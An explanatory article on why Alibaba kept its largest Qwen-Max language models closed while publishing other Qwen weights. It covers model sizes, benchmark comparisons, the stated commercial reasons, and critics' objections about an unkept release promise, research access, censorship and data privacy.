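# Lin Junyang and the closed Qwen-Max models

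## What were the Qwen-Max models, and how did they differ from the Qwen models anyone could download?

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. These models write text by predicting it a fragment at a time. The team behind them worked in Alibaba Cloud, the division that sells computing power and access to AI models. From August 2023 the team published many Qwen models for anyone to download, and by March 2026 they had been downloaded more than one billion times, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Alibaba called its largest models Qwen-Max, and for years it offered them only through its chat site or its paid programming interface (API).

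Lin Junyang, who also goes by Justin Lin, was the Qwen team's technical lead and best-known public voice until he left in March 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits*, he was born in 1993 and joined Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, in 2019 with a master's degree in linguistics from Peking University. In late 2022 Alibaba moved its language and vision researchers into Tongyi Lab, a new unit of its cloud division, and put Lin in charge of the Qwen project. He described himself on the code-sharing site GitHub as the team's "core maintainer". He probably did not decide what to publish, or at least not alone. Insiders told Caixin Global that Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, had set the open-source strategy.

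### Weights, open and closed

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. The resulting values are the model's weights. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Key Concepts*, a page of the Qwen team's documentation, gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters per token in English.

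Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, study it and train it further. Qwen measured the memory use of its 72-billion-parameter model of November 2023 at about 145 gigabytes, spread over two Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model used 49 gigabytes and fit on one chip. A company with that hardware could use the model without sending Alibaba any data. With closed weights, the customer sends text to Alibaba's servers, pays by the token, and depends on Alibaba to keep the model running.

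"Open weights" describes the downloadable models more exactly than "open source", the term Alibaba and most reporters use, because the training data stayed private even for these models. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which grades companies on disclosure, gave Alibaba no credit for naming the public datasets, web crawlers or licensed sources behind the open Qwen3 models. Licences also varied by model size. Of the seven sizes that the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) covers, five carried Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification without asking the owner. The 3-billion-parameter model had a research licence, and the largest, at 72 billion, had Qwen's own licence.

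A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in its layers with many parallel networks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. The open model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion, about 9%, are active for any one token. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Memory use depends on the total, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 235 billion parameters take up about 470 gigabytes and a trillion take up two terabytes.

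### Closed hosting came first

Qwen began as a closed service. In April 2023 Alibaba Cloud opened its first model, under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen, to business customers in China for beta testing on its cloud, according to its press release, reproduced in AAP's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Model to Support Enterprises' Intelligence Transformation*. On 3 August it released downloadable weights for the small Qwen-7B. The Decoder's *Alibaba's cloud computing unit debuts two open source AI language models* described that release as a first for a major Chinese technology company and contrasted it with the "closed-source" Tongyi Qianwen. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users still needed a separate licence to use Qwen-7B.

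Within months, the closed models were much larger than the downloadable ones. On 31 October 2023 Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 through its website, app and API, with "a few hundreds of billions of parameters", according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Releases LLM Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 and Industry-specific Models* (2023). The largest downloadable Qwen model at the time had 14 billion. Qwen released Qwen-72B a month later and told developers in the accompanying notes that the models behind the API were "in-house versions temporarily without details provided".

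The Max name was in use by spring 2024. After publishing models of up to 110 billion parameters, Qwen announced "a larger model", Qwen-Max-0428, and offered it only as a service. It performed only slightly better than the open Qwen1.5-110B. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that another model grades out of ten, it scored 8.96 against 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, it was rated 1186 against 1172. Under the Elo formula, a 14-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

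The Qwen2.5 series, which succeeded Qwen2 in September 2024, also included hosted-only models. Its technical report divides the series into "dense models for opensource" and "MoE models for API service", which were Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus. Qwen did publish MoE models at other times, a small one in March 2024 and a much larger one in April 2025.

Qwen offered closed, hosted models from April 2023, before it had published any weights, and closed models with the Max name from 2024 at the latest. Accounts that treat Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, as the first closed flagship are therefore wrong by more than two years. VentureBeat's coverage could give that impression. It reported that the Qwen3-Max preview lacked an open licence "unlike Qwen's previous open source releases", which is true of those releases but leaves out the earlier Max models. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big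 (and Smaller)* correctly reported that the weights were unavailable, as with Alibaba's other Max models. No Max model had downloadable weights until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same publisher.

### Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025

Qwen2.5-Max came out weeks after another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had published the weights of DeepSeek V3, a large MoE model. Qwen wrote in its launch post that many critical details about scaling such models had become public only with DeepSeek's release. The team pretrained Qwen2.5-Max, also a large MoE, on more than 20 trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for the open Qwen2.5 models. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate curated example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards the kinds of answer that people prefer.

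Qwen compared the finished model with DeepSeek V3 and with two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reported a lead over DeepSeek V3 on four tests:

- Arena-Hard, which approximates human preferences between answers
- LiveBench, a broad test of general ability
- LiveCodeBench, which tests programming
- GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions

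It called its results on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level problems, only "competitive". By 5 February 2025, Qwen2.5-Max ranked seventh overall on Chatbot Arena, which Alibaba did not run, as well as first in mathematics and coding and second on difficult prompts, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen2.5-Max Secures Top Rankings in Chatbot Arena* (2025).

In the launch post, Qwen also compared base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the two later stages. It had to leave out GPT-4o and Claude because it had no access to their base models. Qwen instead compared Qwen2.5-Max with DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and its own Qwen2.5-72B, which all have open weights, and reported significant advantages on most benchmarks. Researchers outside Alibaba could not repeat the comparison because Qwen2.5-Max's base model was also closed.

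Qwen disclosed little else. The post doesn't give the total or active parameter count, the number of experts, or anything about the training data beyond its quantity. It refers readers to the Qwen2.5 technical report, but that report predates the model and names only Turbo and Plus as hosted models. Alibaba Cloud's service documentation, *qwen-max*, gives only an order of magnitude for the model's size, "the hundred-billion parameter scale". Qwen2.5-Max could therefore be slightly larger than the open 72-billion-parameter model or many times larger.

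According to the same documentation, customers who chose the stronger model could not fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). It also handled only 32,768 tokens at a time, while the open Qwen2.5-72B could handle about 128,000. The plain name "qwen-max" pointed to whichever version Alibaba currently ran, so anyone who needed stable behaviour had to request a dated snapshot.

### Qwen3-Max, September 2025

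Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3-Max on Friday 5 September 2025. It was the company's first model with more than a trillion parameters, according to tech360.tv's *Alibaba Launches Trillion-Parameter AI Model Qwen-3-Max-Preview* (2025). The full version followed on 24 September. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Max*, was subtitled "Just Scale it", which fairly describes the method. The model followed the design of the open Qwen3 models and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same total that Qwen had reported for them, though the data may have differed. The clearest difference was size. The team gave the total number of parameters this time, but again did not give the active number.

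Making an MoE model this large work depends on keeping its experts busy. A router left to itself tends to favour a few of them, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training objective, the load-balancing loss, commonly written as

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and an even spread, $L$ is 1; if one expert takes everything, it is 4. The usual practice was to compute this over the small batch of text on each group of chips. That has a drawback: if a batch happens to be all program code, the penalty forces the code out evenly across every expert, and none can specialise in it. Qwen's version, which its researchers described in the paper *Demons in the detail*, computes the balance over the whole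 global batch. Code can then go mostly to some experts and poetry to others, as long as the totals even out.

Alibaba Cloud reported a smooth training run, with no sudden jumps in prediction error and no need to return to an earlier state. Hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model, rose by a relative 30% over Qwen2.5-Max, so a run that had used 30% of the peak would now use 39%. The time lost to hardware failures fell to a fifth of what it had been, and a new method for long texts tripled the training speed on them. Qwen had credited DeepSeek with disclosing this kind of detail eight months earlier, but these details describe how efficiently the model was trained and would not let anyone rebuild it.

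The preview ranked third on the text leaderboard of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The full version fixed 69.6 percent of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, as measured by the projects' own tests. On Tau2-Bench, where a model has to use software tools correctly while serving a simulated customer, it scored 74.8, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes that in Alibaba's tests it generally fell short of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.

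The table compares the closed models with the largest general-purpose Qwen models that people could download. Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 came before the Max name but held the same position.

| Period or generation | Closed model | Disclosed size | Largest open sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 (October 2023) | A few hundred billion | Qwen-72B (November 2023) |
| Qwen1.5 | Qwen-Max-0428 (2024) | Larger than 110 billion | Qwen1.5-110B (2024) |
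| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) | "Hundred-billion parameter scale", MoE | Qwen2.5-72B, dense (September 2024) |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Over 1 trillion, MoE | Qwen3-235B-A22B, MoE (April 2025, updated July) |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | Qwen3-Max-Thinking (January 2026) | Over 1 trillion, MoE | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, MoE (July 2025) |

### How much better was the closed model?

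Qwen3-Max had more than four times the total parameters of the open Qwen3-235B-A22B. VentureBeat reported that the preview of Qwen3-Max beat the July update of the smaller model in Qwen's own benchmarks. Outside measurements showed a much smaller difference. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its page *Qwen3-Max* gives the model 142 points, which placed it 13th of 139 tracked models at release. Alibaba's open models from April and July 2025 have 138 and 143. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also scored Qwen3-Max just behind Qwen3-235B-A22B on its own index, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*.

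The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3-Max. The open model with 143 points has the same release date as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The September version of Qwen3-Max did not. Epoch AI's results on individual benchmarks fit that explanation. The open model scored 87% to Qwen3-Max's 73% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 80% to 73% on GPQA Diamond. But Qwen3-Max led by 49% to 40% on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of plain facts learned in training. Qwen3-Max's larger size seems to have given it more knowledge, while the smaller model made up the difference by reasoning.

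Lin said that the model felt "much smarter" than the benchmarks showed, and that it had strengthened his confidence in scaling, the approach of improving models by making them and their training data larger. Benchmarks miss much of what users notice, and the factual-recall result is consistent with his impression. But he had a stake in the model, his impression is hard to test from outside, and the index scores give it little support.

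Qwen3-Max-Thinking, released in January 2026, was a fairer match for the open reasoning model, and was again available only through the chat site and the API. In September 2025, Alibaba had already reported that an unfinished version earned perfect scores on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT, when it could run code and make many attempts in parallel. The finished model also had a "heavy" mode that works in rounds and uses the lessons from each round in the next. Alibaba Cloud's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits* reports that this mode raised the model's GPQA score from 90.3 to 92.8, using roughly the same number of tokens as ordinary parallel attempts.

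In that announcement Alibaba called the model comparable to GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 19 benchmarks. In its table of scores, Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranked first on four of them. It beat DeepSeek V3.2, the only rival in the table with open weights, on 17, often by a few points. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, it scored 75.3 to DeepSeek's 73.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model independently that month and reported less favorable results. On agentic work, where a model carries out tasks in many steps, Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranked ahead of the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 but behind the other models it was compared with. It also used about 86 million tokens to complete the firm's test suite, some 56 million more than its preview version.

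## What reasons did Lin and Alibaba give for keeping the largest models closed?

Before Lin left in March 2026, neither he nor Alibaba seems to have given a public reason for keeping the Max models closed. Both often explained why Qwen published weights, and they promoted the Max models and told customers where to buy access. Lin may have explained the decision in a post or a Chinese interview that nobody quoted later. Outsiders have mostly offered two explanations: that Max was too large for most developers to use, and that Alibaba wanted to sell it.

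### What Lin said

Lin came closest to a commercial argument in a 2024 WeChat post. He wrote that open release had "helped promote the commercialisation" of Alibaba's models, and that the developers using them were mainly "the core engineers at our potential customers", according to Ann Cao's *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. He thought the company could have been "more aggressive" about open release over the previous year. Robin Li, the head of the rival Chinese company Baidu, had recently said that Baidu kept its Ernie model closed because opening it would not be cost-effective. Lin is not known to have said anything comparable about Max.

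In June 2024 Lin announced the open Qwen2 models on ThursdAI, a podcast where he was a regular guest. According to the show's notes, *Qwen2 Beats Llama-3!*, every model except the largest, which had 72 billion parameters, had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Lin was amazed that an outside group had a fine-tuned version ready on release day, and said he didn't know how they had done it. Nobody outside Alibaba could have done that with a closed model. The notes don't mention Max.

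A year later he spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference, and AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025) has the full transcript. "We keep open sourcing," he said. He explained that developers' feedback helped the team improve its models and that contact with them encouraged it to build more. The team published many sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, because it believed each would find many users, and Lin said each had. It also supplied compressed versions in several formats because users needed them. It tried to use the Apache 2.0 license "for most models".

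Lin also presented Qwen2.5-Max in this talk and praised its benchmark results, but did not mention that its weights were closed. Seconds earlier he had told listeners that they could download the team's saved weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so some may well have assumed that Max was there too. When he said "most models", he was talking about licences, and the exceptions were more likely the open 72-billion-parameter models than the closed ones.

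In January 2026 Lin discussed open release at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged translation. He said people often asked him why Qwen published its models, and that much of it had come about by chance. In 2023 the team had trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model to test ideas cheaply before using them on a 7-billion one. Lin thought the smaller model was almost useless and saw no reason to publish it. A junior colleague replied that many master's and PhD students could not afford experiments on the larger model, and that the smaller one might help them graduate on time. Later, phone manufacturers told the team that 7 billion parameters was too big for them and 1.8 billion too small, so the team made models in between. These stories explain why Qwen released so many small models, but none of them concerned a large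 model that it held back.

He also gave an example of useful feedback. Developers pointed out that when Qwen's image-editing model removed a person from a picture, everything else shifted slightly, which made the result useless for precise work. The team concentrated on fixing this in the next version. But people who pay for a closed model can report such faults too, so the fine-tuned Qwen2 is a better example of what only open weights make possible.

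At the same summit, Lin estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and said that for his team "fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". He did not present this as a reason to close Max or to release it. A company short of computing power might not want to hand its best model to rivals with more chips, but it might equally be glad to let other companies host the model and carry some of the load.

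### What Alibaba's executives said

Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, had more say over the policy than Lin. The Chinese outlet LatePost interviewed him for the release of Qwen3 in April 2025 and described him as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. In *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Pandaily's English version of the interview, Zhou gives two reasons for publishing weights. He says models will become a basic input to production and opening them spreads their use. He also says open release speeds up innovation, because talented people anywhere can contribute and companies can try a free model in their business without hesitation.

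LatePost quoted Zhou a saying by his former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum, that the company in first place always stays closed and the one in second place opens up. It also asked whether Alibaba's leaders had worried about losing sales of closed models. Zhou said there had been no heated discussions. He thought that "not open-sourcing actually carries greater risk", because open technology will at least catch up with closed technology and often develops faster. His examples were Android, the phone operating system, and Spark, a program for processing large datasets.

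Lin said that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 suited phones, the 8-billion one suited PCs and cars, and companies liked the 32-billion one best for large-scale use. He said Alibaba had also released a version of its video model that ran on consumer graphics cards, because many people "might not have huge servers". Asked whether the cloud business or the models came first, he said that they had the same priority, because a weak model would make the cloud's AI services worse and a strong model on a weak cloud could not be cheap to use.

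Qwen2.5-Max came up once in the interview, when LatePost suggested that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had drawn media attention away from it. Zhou replied that one day's traffic was not that important. LatePost did not ask him why Max was closed.

On other occasions, Alibaba's executives spoke as if it had no closed models. Zhou said at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that the Qwen line had "truly achieved full-size, full-modal open source", according to LongPort's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024). At the time, Alibaba Cloud was promoting the closed Qwen-Max as the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 Turbo on OpenCompass, a set of tests. Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, made much the same claim in China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), published on 31 July, five weeks before the closed preview of Qwen3-Max came out. Alibaba also described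 a broad mission for open release in Alizila's *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey*, where it wrote of levelling the playing field for small businesses and entrepreneurs.

Alibaba did, however, publicise the closed models. Qwen told readers of its documentation that there was a proprietary version and an open-weight version, and directed them to Alibaba Cloud for the proprietary one. In February 2025 Alibaba Group advertised Qwen2.5-Max as a cost-efficient service on Model Studio, its platform for AI developers, then immediately praised its latest open releases. It seems to have regarded closed and open models as parts of one product range, and to have felt no need to justify keeping some of them closed.

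Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, linked open models to revenue most clearly. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in early 2026, he contrasted companies that only develop open models, and struggle to earn money from them, with "full-stack" companies that also sell cloud services and applications. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," he said. Alibaba earned money because people trained and ran their models on its infrastructure. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and that AI product revenue had more than doubled year on year for nine consecutive quarters. Alibaba did not say how much of this came from customers running open Qwen models and how much from Max. The same article named Qwen3-Max as Alibaba's flagship but did not mention that this Qwen model was closed.

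There is no known similar statement by Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. In his keynote of 24 September 2025, the day of Qwen3-Max's full release, he called large models the next operating system and the AI cloud the next computer. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, which covers the speech, wrongly describes Qwen3-Max as open source while directing readers to the API.

### Was Max too large to be worth publishing?

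Zhou's remarks could support an argument about size. If Alibaba chose its open models to suit developers' hardware, and few developers have huge servers, then publishing a huge model would help few of them. Alibaba came close to making this argument only after Lin had left, when it promised more open models in "developer-friendly sizes", according to AI Central.

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters $P$ and the number of bits $b$ used to store each one:

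$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

The table gives the results for three model sizes, at the usual 16 bits per weight and compressed to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy. It also shows how many 80-gigabyte data-centre chips are needed to hold the weights.

| Parameters | Example | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Qwen3-32B (open) | 64 GB, 1 chip | 16 GB, 1 chip |
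| 235 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B (open) | 470 GB, 6 chips | 118 GB, 2 chips |
| 1 trillion | Qwen3-Max (closed) | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and compressed models keep some parts at higher precision. Qwen measured 49 gigabytes for its 72-billion-parameter model at four bits, compared with 36 from the formula. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 680 gigabytes.

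Individual developers therefore could not have run Qwen3-Max at home. Even compressed, it would have needed all the memory of a server with eight such chips, or slightly more, but companies and universities with a server or two could have run it. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about as much memory as the open 235-billion-parameter model does at sixteen, and Lin had said that the smaller model had many users. People without a server could have rented access from any company that chose to host the weights.

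Other developers published models of this size. In July 2025, about two months before the Qwen3-Max preview, the Beijing startup Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, which also had a trillion parameters. At AGI-Next, where Lin also spoke, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin described how his team had kept K2's training stable, ChinaTalk reported. The argument was already weak when Qwen2.5-Max came out in January 2025, because Meta's largest open model had 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek R1 had 671 billion. Alibaba weakened it further in August 2026 by publishing the weights of a Max model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

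A better version of the argument is that a giant model takes more work to release and serves fewer people. Zhou told LatePost that a proper open release means more than posting the weights, because developers must be able to use them. Someone has to prepare compressed versions and make sure that the common programs for running models support the new one. But Qwen3-Max followed the design of the open Qwen3 models, which those programs already supported, so the extra work was probably modest. Size is therefore a poor reason to withhold a large model, though it is a good reason to publish small ones too.

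### Did Alibaba keep Max closed in order to sell it?

Free models can bring in paying customers in a few steps:

1. An engineer at a company downloads a small Qwen model and tries it on a real task. It costs nothing, so nobody has to approve a purchase.
2. The company builds software around the model, with instructions and tests that suit the way Qwen responds.
3. As use grows, the company needs more computing power and may rent it from Alibaba Cloud.
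4. Some tasks prove too hard for the small model. The company looks for a stronger one that behaves similarly, and finds Max on Alibaba's platform, priced by the token.

Lin's comment about engineers at potential customers and Zhou's about companies trying free models without hesitation both fit the first step. Tsai described the third. The first three steps would work just as well if Max were open. Closed weights matter at the fourth because they prevent another cloud company from selling the same model for less. Before Lin left, nobody at Alibaba seems to have said publicly that this was why Max stayed closed, but outsiders inferred it. AI Central called the arrangement "freemium", meaning a free basic product with a paid upgrade.

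Alibaba's figures are consistent with the first steps but don't prove them. In July 2024 Zhou reported that downloads of open Qwen models had doubled in two months to more than 20 million, while Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model platform, had grown from 90,000 to 230,000 customers. But Alibaba had cut the price of its flagship model by 97% on 21 May, and Zhou credited the price cuts with bringing in many customers. LongPort also notes that Bailian offered models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama, so some of the new customers may not have come for Qwen.

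At AGI-Next, the Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu gave a reason to charge for the strongest model, though he was talking about the market in general and not about Alibaba. In his example, an employee has ten tasks a day, of which a very good model completes eight or nine and a weaker one five or six. With the weaker model, the employee doesn't know which tasks will fail and has to check them all. Yao said that many Americans therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $50 or $20. He thought that businesses in China were less willing to pay.

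Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies profit from a model they did not train. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian AI developers at Hugging Face, says in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that a developer pays for the training and publishes the weights, and then hosting companies and chipmakers earn the money. Zhou told LatePost that Alibaba Cloud had supported DeepSeek's models from the beginning, because a cloud company should leave the choice of model to the customer. Rival clouds could have hosted Max in the same way if Alibaba had published its weights.

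Wang also gives reasons to think the loss would have been limited. A developer has months to learn its model before release, so at first it can run the model more cheaply than competitors can. By the time they catch up, perhaps three months later, the developer has released a new model. Developers can also use licences against free riders, and Wang said Moonshot and MiniMax had introduced more restrictive ones. Alibaba had written restrictive licences before, for Qwen-7B and the 72-billion-parameter models. It could have published Max and required large hosting companies to pay. Wanting to sell Max would explain why Alibaba might restrict use of the weights, but does not by itself explain why it withheld them entirely.

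Zhou's argument is also a reason not to close Max. If open models always catch up, a company can charge a premium for a closed model only until they do. Meanwhile, developers who want the best open model get used to a competitor's, such as Kimi K2, which was available by September 2025. The premium may also have been small, since Qwen3-Max performed close to its open counterpart in outside tests.

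Zhou could answer that he was defending open release as a strategy for the company, and that Alibaba had limited the risk by opening everything except the top model. His examples fit that position better than a case for full openness. Google publishes the core of Android but keeps its app store and many of its own apps closed. The creators of Spark founded Databricks, which sells a hosted service with closed additions. Each company gives away something that many people build on and charges for something closely related. Wang says some AI companies make a similar compromise, keeping their best models closed but "releas[ing] something to make researchers happy", since researchers like to work where the public can see their work.

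Revenue is therefore a more plausible explanation than size, though it remains an inference. It fits what Lin, Zhou and Tsai said about customers and the cloud, and it gives Alibaba a motive to treat the top model differently.

### Did anyone cite safety?

Some developers withhold weights because nobody can recall them once they are public, and users can train away a model's safeguards. Neither Lin nor Alibaba appears to have given this as a reason for keeping Max closed. Lin mentioned "guardrails" at AGI-Next, but as one of the services the team provided to cloud customers. The risks of open release that Zhou spoke about were commercial and technical.

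Private worries about misuse may have played some part, but they would fit badly with what the team released openly. The open reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B outscored the September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max in science and mathematics, so anyone worried about misuse of Max had reason to worry about the open model too. Alibaba had released the open model under Apache 2.0, the licence Lin recommended to developers because "you don't need to ask us" for permission.

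## What did critics object to, and do the objections hold?

The best-documented complaint about the Max line is that Alibaba broke a promise to release two of its models openly. In February 2025, a month after launching Qwen2.5-Max, the Qwen team released a preview of QwQ-Max, a reasoning model based on it. In the launch post, the team wrote that an open release of both models under Apache 2.0 was "planned soon", but neither model was openly released. Critics also objected that closed weights kept people from studying the models or running them where they liked. When Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, some writers said that Qwen had left its open tradition.

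### The promise of February 2025

The launch post opens with the line "This is a blog created by QwQ-Max-Preview." The team gave the model instructions and published what it generated, including the reasoning text before each passage. Qwen did not publish the instructions, but the reasoning text repeats many of them. The reasoning before the introduction includes "open-sourcing under Apache 2.0" among the points the team had mentioned. The reasoning before the passage on future work includes the team's plans for an app and smaller reasoning models "besides open-sourcing QwQ-Max".

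The reasoning text mentions Qwen2.5-Max only as the model underneath QwQ-Max, not as something the team meant to publish, yet a promise to release it appears twice in the finished post. The model that wrote the post may have added Qwen2.5-Max to the promise on its own. That would be a poor excuse, since somebody at Qwen chose to publish the text, and the part of the promise about QwQ-Max fairly clearly came from the team.

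Reporters did not question the plan. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, wrote that Alibaba had "confirmed" it. In Hong Kong, Yang's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* reported that both models would get the Apache 2.0 licence. A South China Morning Post story, which also ran in The Korea Times as *Alibaba previews new AI reasoning model to challenge DeepSeek R1, OpenAI o1* (2025), reported that the team would open QwQ-Max and "the base version" of Qwen2.5-Max. If that phrase meant the model as it stood after pretraining, outsiders could have used it to repeat the comparison of base models in Qwen's January launch post. But it may only have meant the model on which QwQ-Max was based.

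Qwen quickly kept the smaller part of the promise, releasing QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0 on 5 March 2025, nine days after the preview. The team reported that this 32-billion-parameter model performed comparably to DeepSeek R1, a model about 20 times as large. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported in *QwQ-32B* that compressed copies took up between 17.2 and 34.8 gigabytes, so people could run the model on a good laptop. Alibaba never opened the two Max models, though it did open a much later Max model in August 2026. Neither Lin nor the team seems to have explained the change of plan or formally withdrawn the promise.

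The best defence of keeping Qwen2.5-Max closed is that Qwen soon released something better. At the end of April 2025 it published the Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters, and Alibaba said they were all open source (Fortune, 2025). This gave anyone waiting for a large open reasoning model from Qwen what they wanted, and few developers would have built a product on Qwen2.5-Max after that.

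The model being outdated explains why the team lost interest in releasing it, but not why the release never happened. An outdated model earns little money, so publishing it would have meant little lost revenue. Researchers could still have used it, for example to compare a large Qwen model with its successor. The team could also have briefly announced that it had dropped the plan. The objection holds, although the harm to developers was probably small.

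The promise also weakens some explanations for why Max stayed closed. In February 2025 the team was apparently ready to let anyone, including rival cloud companies, run and sell its largest model. It can't have thought then that the model was too big to be worth publishing or too dangerous to release. Perhaps someone higher up later objected on commercial grounds. Or perhaps the team promised more than it had permission for when it was under pressure to look open, because DeepSeek was publishing five of its code repositories that same week.

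### What users of a closed model could not do

In early 2025 the Hugging Face user quantflex posted *Request to Release Qwen2.5-Max as Open Source Model*, which asked the team for the weights. The user worried that keeping them private would "limit the model's adoption and prevent further research and innovation". Nobody from Qwen seems to have answered.

The point about research is sound. TechRadar's *New DeepSeek AI rival claims to be more powerful* notes that some details of how Qwen2.5-Max works were not public because the model was closed. The weights would have revealed several of them, including the number of parameters and experts, but not the contents of the training data. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity as it processes a text, change parts of it and see how the output changes. Through an API they can only send text and read the reply.

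In January 2026, after vinhnx posted the announcement of Qwen3-Max-Thinking on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, some users discussed how Qwen models handle questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. One user, jampekka, suspected that the new model's behaviour came from a separate safety mechanism, and wrote that it "remains to be seen how much censorship is baked into the weights". Nobody outside Alibaba could check, because they could not run the model without whatever filters the company had put around it. People could examine the open models, however. The open Qwen3-235B-A22B described the famous photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks, and added that China censors it. Another user ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at home and read its reasoning text, which stated that the Chinese government considers the events a threat to stability and that the answer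 should avoid specifics. That model did answer, but guardedly.

Privacy was a more common worry. A Hacker News user who learned that the model was available only through Qwen's own API replied, "No thanks." The same user was happy to use Kimi and GLM, two open Chinese model families, because American companies such as Fireworks host them and the data need not go to China. Wanting an American host is different from wanting to run a model at home, and more realistic for a model with a trillion parameters. McGuinness (2025), in the otherwise enthusiastic newsletter post *Qwen Goes to the Max*, also pointed out that American hosts offered most Qwen models but only Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max.

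Alibaba partly addressed this objection by selling Qwen3-Max from Singapore as well as Beijing, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*. Singapore customers paid $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, which was 39% and 74% more than the Beijing prices of $0.861 and $3.441. But they were still sending their text to a Chinese company, and a reader commenting on McGuinness's post pointed out that China's National Intelligence Law requires companies operating there to cooperate with the state. The Singapore service could help customers who trust Alibaba but have to keep data out of mainland China, though it does little for those who don't trust the company.

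Customers also could not count on keeping the same model. VentureBeat warned companies that questions about versions, stability and availability might complicate their planning while Qwen3-Max was a preview. Alibaba's dated snapshots largely solved the problem of models changing without notice, but Alibaba could still retire a snapshot, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely. Alibaba also controlled fine-tuning and did not allow it for Qwen2.5-Max. Even when a company sells fine-tuning through an API, it decides which methods customers can use.

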